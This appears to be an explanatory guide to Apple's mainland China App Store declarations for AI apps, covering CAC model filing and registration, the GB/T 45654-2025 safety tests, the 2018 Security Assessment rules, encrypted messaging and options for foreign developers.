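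The company fills in its name, the type of service, the field of use and the type of algorithm. A Guangzhou government guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main documents: a signed commitment, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and the text the authorities will publish.

Under Article 24 of the 2022 rules, a company must file within ten working days after launching the service. Article 25 then gives regulators 30 working days to issue a number or explain what is missing. Apple requires the number before it lists the app, so a company that files after launch, as the rules allow, would have to launch somewhere other than Apple's mainland store.

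### Model filing

Article 17 of the Interim Measures, quoted in Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), requires only a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The Measures don't mention a separate model filing, but the CAC has applied Article 17 in practice by requiring one. The company applies through its provincial CAC office, which passes the application to the national CAC for approval.

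Many developers find it hard to tell whether they need a model filing or only a registration. Sabio, in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026), says this depends on who controls and operates the model. If the recipe studio only writes instructions for a filed model, such as "suggest vegetarian dishes", registration may be enough. Registration is also often enough if the app looks up recipes in a database and passes them to the model, though the local office may disagree. But if the studio trains the model further on its own data, or runs a downloaded open-source model unchanged on its own server, it probably needs a full filing.

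Sabio writes for AppInChina, which sells help with these procedures, and so has some interest in making them look demanding. The CAC's notices are too brief to confirm every distinction, but they limit registration to apps that directly call a filed model.

A full application describes the company, the model and its training data. It also includes a safety assessment, the user agreement and privacy policy, and test accounts in case officials want to try the product. According to Sabio, applications often stall because the product doesn't match the paperwork, for example when a content filter described in the safety assessment doesn't work.

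A company that had to start a full model filing in November would probably miss Apple's January 31 deadline.

### Registration

Registration exists because the model's owner has already been through the tests. In Beijing, an app that calls a filed model may go online once it registers, according to *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026), a notice from the city's CAC office (网信北京). The developer is still responsible for the app's content controls, labels, privacy practices and complaint channels.

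Sabio writes that "any use of an AI Model must be registered", which is broader than the official texts. The Guangzhou guide limits registration to services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilize people. A small developer may find it easier to register than to argue that its app can't do either, especially because officials have not published a clear test.

A public service with a model filing or registration may still need an algorithm filing. Chinese practitioners call this 双备案 (double filing). The recipe studio could therefore have its own launch number and algorithm filing number, while its supplier has a model filing.

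### What the safety tests look for

The current tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full English translation. Some of the companies that take the tests helped draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not mandatory, but its stated purposes include supporting filing and registration, and Sabio calls it the technical baseline for applicants.

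Its predecessor was TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Most of the numbers are the same in both. Each lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
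| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invading privacy, using someone's likeness | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers about medicine or finance | 20 |

The first group includes political content as well as material that most countries would want a chatbot to avoid. Some of the political risks are vague. For instance, the standard does not define "harming the national image", so a company has to guess whether a blunt answer about air pollution or a past famine would count. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) links the standards to Chinese leaders' concern that AI could produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

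The 2024 document also told companies to watch for longer-term dangers, but it set no test for them. These dangers include AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps someone make malware or biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard doesn't list them among its 31 risks, although some dangerous answers could fall under national security or banned content.

### Checks on the training data

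A company must check each source of training data before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the sampled material is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the first 29 risks in the table, the company can't use that source. A source can be a whole website, so a company could have to exclude a large forum because of a small share of its posts.

The company then filters all its data and tests the result. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must be clean. The 2024 document required one sample of 4,000 from the entire training set. The 2025 standard requires one for each type of data, so a company that trains a model on text, images and audio must have people check at least 12,000 items.

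The company also needs licenses for open-source data, contracts for purchased data and authorization records for anything users typed in. It must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. The 2024 document also banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The data source requirements in the 2025 standard omit that ban, although the 5% rule would still exclude much of the same material.

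### Test questions and pass rates

To test the model itself, the company writes three banks of questions:

- at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks and could draw out a bad answer;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer;
- at least 500 questions that it should *not* refuse.

The last bank prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses or dodges anything sensitive. It must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The model has to answer these questions while avoiding the 31 risks.

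The company must update the question banks at least once a month. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting risky content and updates it weekly. The 2025 standard added a requirement that the questions cover every language the service supports and every kind of output, such as text, images or video.

Suppose the recipe studio's supplier tests its model. It draws 1,000 questions at random from the largest question bank, and human reviewers find a risk in 88 of the answers. The pass rate is (1,000 − 88) ÷ 1,000 = 91.2%, just above the required 90%. Software then checks the answers to another 1,000 questions and flags 104. The pass rate is now 89.6%, so the model fails the software check despite passing the human review.

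Next the supplier draws 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 285 (95%) of the questions it should refuse, and it passes by refusing 288. It may refuse at most 15 (5%) of the questions it should answer, but it refuses 18 and fails. The supplier now has to make the model safer in some answers and less cautious in others, which can be difficult because training a model to refuse more often tends to make it refuse harmless questions too.

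The standard applies the 90% test to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so the supplier can't pass it by adding a filter that hides bad answers from users. A filter still helps the finished service, which officials may test separately.

These are averages, so a model can pass with a serious weakness. If the largest bank has 2,000 questions and only the minimum 50 on separatism, a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that got all 25 wrong would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test might not catch this either. If a bank of 500 has 20 questions on separatism, a draw of 300 would include about 12, and a model can pass even if it answers 15 questions it should refuse.

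### How strict the tests are

A company writes its own questions. Under the 2024 document, it could run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. An in-house report needed signatures from the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment, though one person could sign in two roles. The company could report partial compliance if it explained the failures and its plan to fix them. The document did not specify whether regulators would then accept the filing.

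The 2025 standard is stricter in some ways. It rates a model "non-compliant" on output safety if the model misses any of the expected results, so the supplier in the example would fail. But only the 90% pass rate appears in the main text. The refusal thresholds and the 96% and 98% marks for training data were main requirements in the 2024 document and are now in an appendix labeled "for reference".

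CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, questions how far officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. The test results would help answer this, but the CAC's notices list only the services that have completed the process, not their scores or the number of applicants that failed.

The standard also covers the service around the model. Users must have an easy way to stop the company from training on what they type, such as an option they can reach in four clicks or fewer. A model that runs on a phone needs a security module that checks its output against a keyword library and keeps safety logs. The phone must be able to upload or export those logs. The 2024 document had no section on such models.

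### How many services have a number

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed model filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, a notice the CAC (国家网信办) published on November 20, 2026.

| Date | Model filings | Registrations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* |
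| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 | Sabio |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 国家网信办 |

Registrations are growing faster. Local offices added 224 in September and October, up from 133 in the previous two months, while new model filings rose only from 124 to 133. The CAC had targeted missing filings and registrations in a nationwide enforcement campaign in 2026, which may have prompted some developers to register. Apple's announcement came in mid-November, too late to have caused the increase. On November 19, Beijing alone announced another 106 registrations.

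### Looking up a service

The CAC publishes the list of model filings as an attachment to its April 2, 2024 notice, 国家互联网信息办公室关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告, and updates the list periodically. The November notice links to it. Readers can search the list for the Chinese name of the model or its owner.

Searching for a product by its everyday name may not work. Alibaba's Qwen is easy enough to find as 通义千问大模型, but Sabio's list of examples gives the ByteDance model behind the Doubao chatbot as 云雀大模型 (Skylark) and the model behind Kimi as "Moonshot". If the product name fails, the company's full legal name is a better search term. It should match the name on the supplier's authorization letter.

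Checking the entry again just before submitting the form is also worthwhile, because a letter with an old name could fail. One filed service changed its details in September or October.

Local CAC offices publish notices of new registrations, so a registered app is easiest to find in the notices from its developer's province or city. Algorithm filings are in a separate system, and a service missing from the model list may still have an algorithm filing.

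According to 国家网信办, apps and functions that are already online should show the name of the model they use and its filing number or launch number, either prominently or on a product details page. Developers can use this information to quickly check which model a competitor uses.

### Who can apply

A company applies to the CAC office in the province where it is registered, according to Sabio, so a foreign company with no Chinese entity has no obvious place to apply. The Interim Measures cover services supplied from abroad, and none of the rules described here explicitly bars a foreign applicant. But Sabio lists finding a suitable Chinese applicant among the main obstacles for foreign companies, and in practice most of them probably need a Chinese subsidiary or partner to apply.

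Sabio suggests running the Chinese version of the app through a Chinese entity, using a model that already has a filing, and registering the app. The entity may need other Chinese internet licenses first. A full filing is harder for a foreign company because it must document its training data in detail and, if another foreign company owns the model, get that company to cooperate.

Someone who makes apps alone may have to set up a company before applying, even though Apple lets individuals join its developer program. Although the 2025 standard defines a service provider as "an organization or individual", the Guangzhou guide describes algorithm filing as a duty of companies and institutions, and the 2024 document requires a legal representative's signature on an in-house safety report.

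### The missing registration number

A registered app has a launch number instead of the filing number Apple requests, and the CAC distinguishes between the two. Apple does not say in its instructions whether a launch number is enough, even though apps that call someone else's model are normally registered.

The most natural reading is that the developer enters the *supplier's* model filing number and uploads the authorization letter, which must contain that number. Apple can check the number against the CAC's list. On this reading, Apple doesn't need the launch number. The recipe studio could instead enter its own algorithm filing number, if it has one, but it would still need the letter.

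An app could pass Apple's check with a valid letter even if its developer had never registered with the local CAC office. Apple could also keep a properly registered app off the mainland store, even though Beijing's own notice allows it online, if the app's supplier refuses to write a letter that names the developer.

Apple may accept registration documents in practice, but a developer who relies on this could lose weeks, since Apple reviews a failed declaration again only with the next version of the app. It would be safer to enter the supplier's filing number, upload the authorization letter and keep proof of registration ready in case a reviewer asks. If the form allows more than one attachment, the developer could include the proof from the start.

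Apple's label for model filings, "Large Language Model," is also narrower than the procedure, since the CAC's list includes image and video generators as well as language models. A developer whose app uses a filed image model should presumably still choose this option, because the number comes from the same list.

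## What is the Security Assessment, and why does it cover encrypted messaging?

For the Security Assessment, a company reviews its own online service or pays an outside body to review it. The company then sends a report to the authorities, who check it and may visit. The review covers whether the company can identify its users, keep records, control content and help officials. It is separate from the safety tests for models, which examine what a model produces.

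The rules date from November 2018, when few people outside research labs had used generative AI. Sabio's *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services* lists the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security as the issuers. As the full title specifies, the rules cover services "with Attribute of Public Opinions or Capable of Social Mobilization".

### Which services need an assessment

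Article 2, in DigiChina's English *Translation* (2018), covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, communication groups, short videos, livestreaming, information sharing and mini-apps. It also covers any other service that lets the public express opinions or could incite people to take part in a particular activity. It sets no minimum number of users, so even a small fishing app with a comment section seems to be covered.

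A company must assess such a service before launching it, and again before introducing new technology that greatly changes the service's power to influence opinion or mobilize people. It must also do an assessment and submit its report within 30 working days if a marked rise in users has the same effect, if harmful content spreads and existing safeguards fail to contain it, or if local regulators or police notify it in writing.

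An old assessment can therefore become outdated. A social app that passed in 2022 and added an image generator in 2026 may need a new one. Apple does not ask for the assessment's date in its instructions, so it might accept the old documents even if the law requires new ones.

Rogier Creemers, who translated the provisions, notes in his introduction that they made companies inspect themselves more but placed no new limits on what people could post. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media policy, attributes the added self-inspection to the government's desire to prepare for shocks from new technology instead of reacting to them.

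### What the company must examine

Article 5 tells the company to judge whether its service is legal and whether its safeguards work, with particular attention to:

- the staff and departments responsible for security and for checking content;
- checks on users' real identities, and storage of their registration details;
- logs of accounts, times and types of use, network addresses and devices, along with records of what users post;
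- controls on illegal and harmful material in usernames, group names, posts, reposts, comments and group chats;
- technical protection for personal data, and measures against the spread of harmful content and loss of control over "social mobilization";
- a system for handling complaints;
- arrangements for giving technical or data support to internet regulators;
- similar arrangements for helping the police and state security agencies.

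Suppose the recipe studio adds a feed where users post AI pictures of their dishes and comment on each other's. For the assessment, the studio would have to explain how it could trace a comment to a real person, who removes illegal posts, and which employee handles police requests for records.

### From the report to a "pass"

Companies submit their reports through the police ministry's National Internet Security Management Service Platform. The reports go to both the police and the CAC's local counterparts, at city or district level or higher.

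The platform also handles public security filing (公安备案), a separate procedure. Operators must apply for it within 30 days of opening a website or app, according to a Huawei Cloud user guide. A screenshot of this filing would not prove that an app had passed a Security Assessment, even though both procedures use the same website.

A company that finds weaknesses during its assessment must fix them before writing its report. The report describes the service, its hardware and software, where the company runs it and which licenses it holds. It also covers the safeguards, how well they work and the assessment's conclusion.

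Both authorities then review the report on paper. They can ask for an explanation if something is unclear, or order a new assessment if the report has gaps or the method was clearly unsuitable. They can also inspect the company on site, normally together. For services with larger risks to national security or public order, provincial authorities bring in experts. The provisions set no deadline for any of these steps, which is a problem for a developer who needs the result before January 31.

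The provisions do not describe a "passed" status either. Huawei accepts a platform screenshot that shows an on-site inspection result of "Passed" or a review status of "Approved". Apple's "pass" or "passed review" probably refers to the same outcomes. Huawei directs questions about an inspection's progress to the developer's local cyberspace and police offices.

Apple's and Huawei's stores are stricter than the provisions on one point. Article 7 requires a company to submit its report before launch but does not require it to wait for officials to finish reviewing it, whereas Apple and Huawei want to see the result of that review. Developers who depend on those stores therefore need something close to official permission.

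A developer can't avoid the wait by using someone else's report. Huawei says companies may not authorize others to use their assessments, because each provider must examine its own service and take responsibility for the result. The recipe studio can rely on its supplier's model filing if it has the right letter, but it needs its own Security Assessment if its feed requires one.

If a company refuses to do an assessment, the authorities can announce on the platform that its service carries security risks and place it under closer supervision. The provisions set no fines of their own, and other laws apply to any illegal activity.

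### How the assessment came to cover AI

The provisions always covered "new technologies and new applications", but regulators first applied this wording prominently to AI in 2021. The events began with Clubhouse, an American app for live audio conversations. *China Blocks Clubhouse* (Lemert and Runde, 2021) reported that people in mainland China had used the app to talk unusually freely until the authorities blocked it on February 8.

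Chinese companies soon began making similar apps. On March 18, the CAC announced that regulators and police had summoned 11 companies over voice-based social apps and deepfake technology that had not gone through security assessments. Xinhua's *China strengthens security assessment of voice software, apps involving 'deepfake' tech* (2021) named Xiaomi and the video platform Kuaishou among them, and The Independent's *China summons technology firms over voice software security* (2021) added Alibaba and Tencent. The authorities told the companies to carry out assessments and fix security weaknesses.

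Caixin's *Clubhouse Knockoffs, ‘Deepfakers’ Land on Cyber Regulator’s Radar* (2021) linked both voice chat apps and face-swapping tools to the 2018 tests of public opinion and social mobilization. Voice chat apps fit easily under a rule that explicitly covers chat rooms. Face-swapping tools are a less obvious match because they make clips but don't necessarily provide a place to post them. Regulators presumably reasoned that a convincing fake could influence a large audience once people shared it.

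Two later rules, the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures, explicitly require assessments of AI services that could influence opinion or mobilize people, but neither sets out its own procedure. Both refer to existing state provisions, which, judging by Huawei's list of rules, include the 2018 provisions.

This history helps interpret Apple's unclear phrase "distributing AI-generated or synthetic content". Under Article 2 of the 2018 provisions, a public feed of AI pictures clearly counts. A chatbot that answers one person at a time is harder to classify, because its users are not speaking to the public. But the CAC bases model filing on an article of the Interim Measures that applies only to services with these same properties, and more than 1,200 services have completed that filing. Regulators evidently interpret these properties broadly, so the developer of a public chatbot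 takes a risk by answering "no".

### What end-to-end encryption does

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most apps encrypt messages on their way to the company's server, where the company can unscramble them, search them for banned words, store them and send them on.

With end-to-end encryption, the company never has the key that unlocks messages. In simplified form, the recipient's phone creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and shares the other. The sender's phone locks the message with the shared key, and only the secret key can unlock it. The company's server passes along data it can't read. Signal, a nonprofit messaging service, tells users that neither it nor anyone else can read their messages or listen to their calls.

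This protects what people say, but depending on the design, the company may still know who contacted whom, when, and from which network address.

### Which rule covers encrypted messaging?

The 2018 provisions are the most likely basis for this part of Apple's requirement. They never mention encryption, but they do name chat rooms and communication groups, so they cover apps with group chats whether or not the chats are encrypted. The developer of an app that allows only one-to-one chats would have a better argument that the provisions don't apply.

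Apple's example therefore doesn't match the provisions very well. A developer who offers ordinary group chat without end-to-end encryption might answer no to Apple's question, even though the provisions cover that feature. The safer course is to check the provisions as well as Apple's two examples.

Apple had already enforced this rule in February 2026, when it removed Bitchat, a messaging app developed by Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, at the CAC's request. The CAC alleged a breach of Article 3 of the 2018 provisions, according to Mendes's *Apple pulls Jack Dorsey’s messaging app from the Chinese App Store*. Apple also withdrew the test version in China, as Finance Magnates' *Apple Removes Dorsey’s Bitchat in China Citing "Social Mobilization Rules"* reported.

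Bitchat sends messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth, without an internet connection. Its downloads reportedly rose during protests and shutdowns in other countries. The app has no accounts or servers, so its developer would have no identities to verify and no logs to give the police. It is hard to see how the app could pass an assessment in its current form. The allegation as reported concerned the missing assessment and did not mention encryption, but the case shows that the CAC applies the 2018 provisions to messaging apps and expects Apple to act on them.

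### Encryption and the duty to monitor

An encrypted messenger could meet several of the assessment's demands. It could verify users' identities, log when they connect, and check usernames and group names if it keeps those unencrypted. It could also let people report abusive messages, because the recipient's phone can send the company a readable copy.

The company can't keep readable records of encrypted messages, or find banned material in a group chat unless someone reports it. If the police ask for a conversation, it can give them account details and connection times but not the text. It could scan messages on the phone before encrypting them, but users who chose the app for privacy would have reason to feel misled.

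The provisions don't explicitly require a service to be able to read every message. Creemers describes the CAC's approach as focused on outcomes, which in theory allows other safeguards, such as small groups or limits on forwarding. But local officials decide whether those safeguards are sufficient, and Apple does not name any encrypted messenger that has passed the assessment.

China's amended *Cybersecurity Law* (CSET) also requires real names for instant messaging, as well as technical support for police and state security investigations. The Counterterrorism Law goes further by requiring internet companies to help with decryption in terrorism cases.

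The best-known encrypted messengers are no longer on the mainland store. In April 2024, Apple removed WhatsApp after the CAC cited national security concerns, according to Apple's statement in Hong Kong Free Press' *Apple removes WhatsApp, Threads from App Store in China on government orders* (2024). Signal and Telegram disappeared at about the same time. IAPP's *China orders removal of messaging apps from Apple store* noted that an anonymous source attributed the removals to political content on the apps, which Apple disputed. Apple's new question will therefore mostly concern smaller messengers and apps in which encrypted chat is a side feature, such as a tool for talking to a doctor.

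### A draft law that would go further

On January 31, 2026, the Ministry of Public Security published a draft law on preventing cybercrime. Article 51 would require network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical interfaces, decryption and other help for criminal investigations in general, as well as for terrorism and national security. The ministry would work out the details with other departments. Article 14 would ban illegally making, providing or using tools that officials designate as having the function of evading supervision.

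In *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, Nie (2026) reads Article 14 as a strict ban on end-to-end encrypted messaging apps. That goes beyond the text, which doesn't name such apps and leaves provincial or higher authorities to designate tools. Article 51 may be the bigger problem for these apps, because a company without the keys can't decrypt messages and would have to redesign its app or risk a fine. In *China* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls the bill's sweeping provisions a significant threat to human rights.

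In its explanation of the draft, the ministry says that punishing individual cases after the fact can't contain online crime, and it calls service providers the "first line of defense". The explanation doesn't discuss encrypted messaging. Officials also present themselves as protectors of privacy. *Ministry seeks opinions for new electronic evidence gathering rules* (Yang, 2026) reports that when the ministry proposed new rules on electronic evidence in May, it said they would strengthen the secrecy of communications. But those rules govern how police collect evidence, and a promise to handle messages carefully doesn't prevent police from reading them.

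The draft is an unlikely basis for Apple's requirement. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China* listed it as not yet enacted in February 2026, and Nie expected it to pass by late 2027. If it passes in this form, app stores would have to detect and block apps that lack a required license or filing. The authorities could fine a store that failed to do so up to 5 million yuan (about $725,000) in serious cases, and could suspend its business.

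## What must different kinds of app do?

The five apps in this table are invented examples. The answers are the most likely ones under Apple's instructions and the Chinese rules, but some are debatable.

| Illustration | AI declaration | Security Assessment declaration | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator with no AI | No | No | None |
| Chinese chatbot on its maker's own filed model | Yes | Probably yes | The maker's filing number and registered name; assessment screenshot and report |
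| Small study app that calls a filed Chinese model | Yes | Yes if students can share AI answers in the app; otherwise unclear | The supplier's filing details and authorization; assessment documents if needed |
| Photo editor that alters faces | Yes | Probably yes | Algorithm filing details; authorization if the technology is another company's; assessment documents |
| Foreign writing app that calls an American model | Yes, unless the AI is off in mainland China | Unclear; no if the AI is off | No suitable filing exists |

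### The calculator

The calculator's developer uploads nothing, but should check the app for AI built by others. If the app includes another company's advertising or help software and that software opens a chatbot, the app offers a chatbot.

A developer can answer no if the app's camera feature only reads a handwritten sum, but the answer becomes yes if a model then writes an explanation of the solution.

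Apple's Writing Tools, which rewrite and summarize text, will work throughout iOS in mainland China, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026), so they could appear in a calculator's notes field. Apple's instructions don't cover this situation, but a developer who has only added a text box has a good case for answering no, because Apple supplies the feature as part of iOS.

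### The Chinese chatbot

A company with its own filed model needs no authorization from anyone else. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were among the filed services by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

The most likely problem is a mismatch in company names. Large technology groups often divide their work among subsidiaries, so the subsidiary that filed the model may not be the one that holds the Apple developer account. A reviewer who compares the two names could conclude that the model belongs to someone else. A letter from one subsidiary to the other would prevent this and takes little effort.

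### The study app

Suppose an app uses a filed Chinese model to explain physics problems that students photograph. The developer enters the supplier's filing number and uploads a letter that names the developer. If students can post the explanations to a class board, the app also distributes AI-generated content and needs a Security Assessment.

If the app reads its explanations aloud in a synthetic voice from a different supplier, the voice may need its own filing details and letter, because text-to-speech is also deep synthesis. Apple's instructions describe only one filing, but putting both letters in a single file would at least let the reviewer see them.

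The developer might also change suppliers later, say for a lower price. The change happens on the developer's server, so mainland users need no update, but the filing number Apple holds would then be wrong. Apple reviews updated declarations when the developer submits the next version of the app, so it makes sense to change suppliers and release a new version at the same time.

### The photo editor

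The developer of a face-swapping app answers yes on Apple's declaration, even if the app never sends a picture off the phone. The developer would normally also give an algorithm filing number.

Many photo-editing apps license their face tools from a specialist company. Both the app's developer and the specialist may have to file, according to Han Kun, but Apple would apparently accept the specialist's filing number with a letter. The developer could therefore pass Apple's check without having made a filing that Chinese rules require of it.

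Cropping and brightening a photo don't need a declaration. A slider that narrows the jaw is harder to classify, because some of these tools use AI and others only stretch the image geometrically. A reviewer can't tell which by looking, so a developer who answers no because the slider doesn't use AI should explain this in the notes to App Review.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions let the developer of a face-editing tool assess the tool's security itself, but Apple wants a result from the police ministry's platform. If the tool only saves pictures to the phone, the developer could argue that it distributes nothing, but that argument fails if the app has a public gallery.

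### The foreign writing app

Suppose a company in Toronto sells a writing app that sends users' drafts to a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. If the feature works in mainland China, the company must answer yes on Apple's declaration, but it has no filing number to enter.

There is no sign that any of the three companies has a model in the CAC's registry, and Apple's experience suggests that none does. The article that sets the scope of the Interim Measures contains no nationality test, so the consumer technology site Techlicious overstates the law when it says that Apple's usual AI partners don't qualify in China, where services must run on models and infrastructure from locally licensed companies. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reported that Apple and Samsung were both on the CAC's July 2026 list of cleared phone services. In practice,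 though, Apple cleared its service through a Chinese subsidiary and found a Chinese partner.

The American companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic list the places where customers may use their models, and those lists have left out mainland China. OpenAI began blocking requests from unsupported places in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. A supplier that prohibits use in China is unlikely to sign a letter authorizing it. Suppliers' terms can change, so developers should read the current versions.

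Buying the same model through a cloud company doesn't solve the problem, because Apple wants the letter from the model's owner and the owner still has no filing.

### Changing the model, switching it off or leaving

The Toronto company could use a filed Chinese model for its mainland users. In 2024, a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign device makers that did this would find a "simple and straightforward approval process", according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). Apple's filing came nearly 20 months after that statement.

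A small app has to meet far fewer requirements than an iPhone, but its developer would still need a supplier's letter and probably a Chinese entity to register the app. The developer would also have to rewrite the app's instructions for the new model, test the results and tell users that their drafts now go to a different company. Few developers that start in December will finish by January 31. The effort makes most sense for an app with many paying customers in China.

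Geoblocking is much quicker. The company switches the AI off in mainland China, answers no on Apple's declaration and uploads nothing. Users keep the editor, spelling checker and saved documents. This works badly if the AI is the whole app, because there would be little left to sell. Mainland subscribers who paid for the AI may also want refunds.

The company could also withdraw the app from the mainland China App Store. This takes minutes, and the company can relist the app later with the right documents. But people who already have the app may keep using it, and the Interim Measures cover services to the mainland public whether or not an app is still in a store. The company should therefore switch off the AI for those users too. After that, it might as well keep the rest of the app in the store, unless China brings in too little money to justify the paperwork.

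For most foreign developers, geoblocking is the best choice before the deadline. It doesn't prevent them from adding a Chinese model later.

### Making a geoblock work

An app can use Apple's software to look up which country's App Store a customer uses, and the developer's server can estimate the customer's location from their IP address. The store check misses a Beijing resident with an American Apple Account, and the location estimate misses anyone in mainland China whose VPN routes their traffic through another place, such as Singapore.

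Apple doesn't specify a geoblocking method. On iPhones bought outside mainland China, it has blocked its own AI, Apple Intelligence, only when the user is on the mainland and also has a mainland account, so a tourist with a French account could use it in Shanghai. Apple may therefore accept a geoblock with similar gaps, though it has not told developers so. The Interim Measures make no exception based on a person's account.

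A cautious developer would switch the AI off if either check indicates mainland China, or if the server can't determine the country. The block should be on the server, so the developer can correct a mistake without waiting for App Review.

In March 2026, some iPhone and iPad users in China were briefly able to turn on Apple Intelligence before it was cleared. *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China* (Ma, 2026) reports that Apple blamed a software bug and said it had fixed the problem quickly. The features were available for about an hour, and people who had activated them could keep using them, according to Deep News' *Apple's AI Service for China Receives Official Green Light After Two-Year Wait*, which misdates the episode to July.

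You Yunting, a lawyer in Shanghai, said the error exposed Apple to administrative penalties, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*. The CAC still cleared the service just over three months later. A small foreign developer can't count on the same patience, but the episode suggests that a brief leak, quickly fixed, doesn't necessarily ruin a company's chances of approval.

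### Apple Intelligence in China

Apple had to solve much the same problem as the Toronto company. Its Shanghai subsidiary, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), received its filing on July 8, 2026, according to Deep News, and the CAC announced it a week later. The filing covers iPhones. Apple needs separate approvals to offer the features on iPads, Macs and its Vision Pro headset, according to MacDailyNews.

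After the filing, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also gave Apple permits in October to add two Alibaba models, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, to several iPhones, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). These permits are for devices, so app developers don't need them.

Alibaba is Apple's main Chinese partner, and its Qwen takes the place that ChatGPT has elsewhere. Users can ask Qwen questions through Siri, have it write text, or point the camera at something and select "Ask Qwen". Apple asks permission before sending Qwen a question, document or image, and Alibaba says it won't train its models on the exchanges, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026).

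Baidu's role is less clear. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Reuters that the features would use models from both Baidu and Alibaba. But PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* cites a different Reuters report, which said Apple had trained its own model with Alibaba's support. Both reports could be true if Apple's model handles routine work and its partners' models handle the rest. A filing in the name of Apple's own subsidiary fits that arrangement but doesn't prove it, since the company offering a service can file it even when others supply part of the technology.

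MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026) reports that developers in China could turn on Apple Intelligence in a test version of iOS 27.3 from the start of November. Apple sent developers a third test version on December 1, and the public release was due later that month, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

The first release includes translation, summaries, photo cleanup and writing tools, but not Apple's new Siri AI or its image generator, Image Playground. Apple has in effect combined two of the options open to the Toronto company by using a Chinese model for some features and withholding others.

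### Apps that use Apple's built-in model

A diary app that uses the iPhone's built-in Apple language model to suggest titles isn't exempt from the Interim Measures just because the model runs on the phone and the diary never leaves it. In its July notice, which its Beijing office (网信北京) republished, the CAC applied the Measures to services that run on the phone itself (手机端侧).

The model belongs to Apple, so on a plain reading the diary app's developer needs Apple's filing details and a letter from Apple. The letter would presumably come from Apple's Shanghai subsidiary and name the developer, and Apple would then check the letter it had issued. Apple has published no such letter and no instructions for this case. Apple could easily fix this by adding a "uses Apple's model" option to the form.

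Apple's general advice to developers is to check whether the model is available as soon as the app opens, because availability depends on the region and the hardware. This advice, from the Apple developer forum thread *Recommended App Store distribution strategy for apps that require Foundation Models*, doesn't mention Chinese filings.

Before iOS 27.3, the title feature doesn't work on iPhones sold in mainland China, so the developer can reasonably answer no. That update could make the feature work there without any change to the app, and the answer would become wrong. Apple has announced only its own features, so it is unclear whether it will give other companies' apps access to the model at launch.

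Until Apple explains, the diary's developer should switch the feature off for mainland users in the app's own code, then answer no. Relying on the model being unavailable there is riskier.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that its owner lets anyone download. Developers can put a small one inside an iPhone app and run it with Apple's MLX or CoreAI software, so the app needs neither Apple's model nor a model company's server.

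If the developer uses a filed Chinese model unchanged, registration may be enough. The Guangzhou guide applies registration to services that directly call a filed model through an API "or other means", which might include a copy of the model on the phone. But Sabio says open-source models that developers run on their own servers probably need a full filing. Neither source deals with a copy inside an app, so a developer should ask the local CAC office before relying on the guide.

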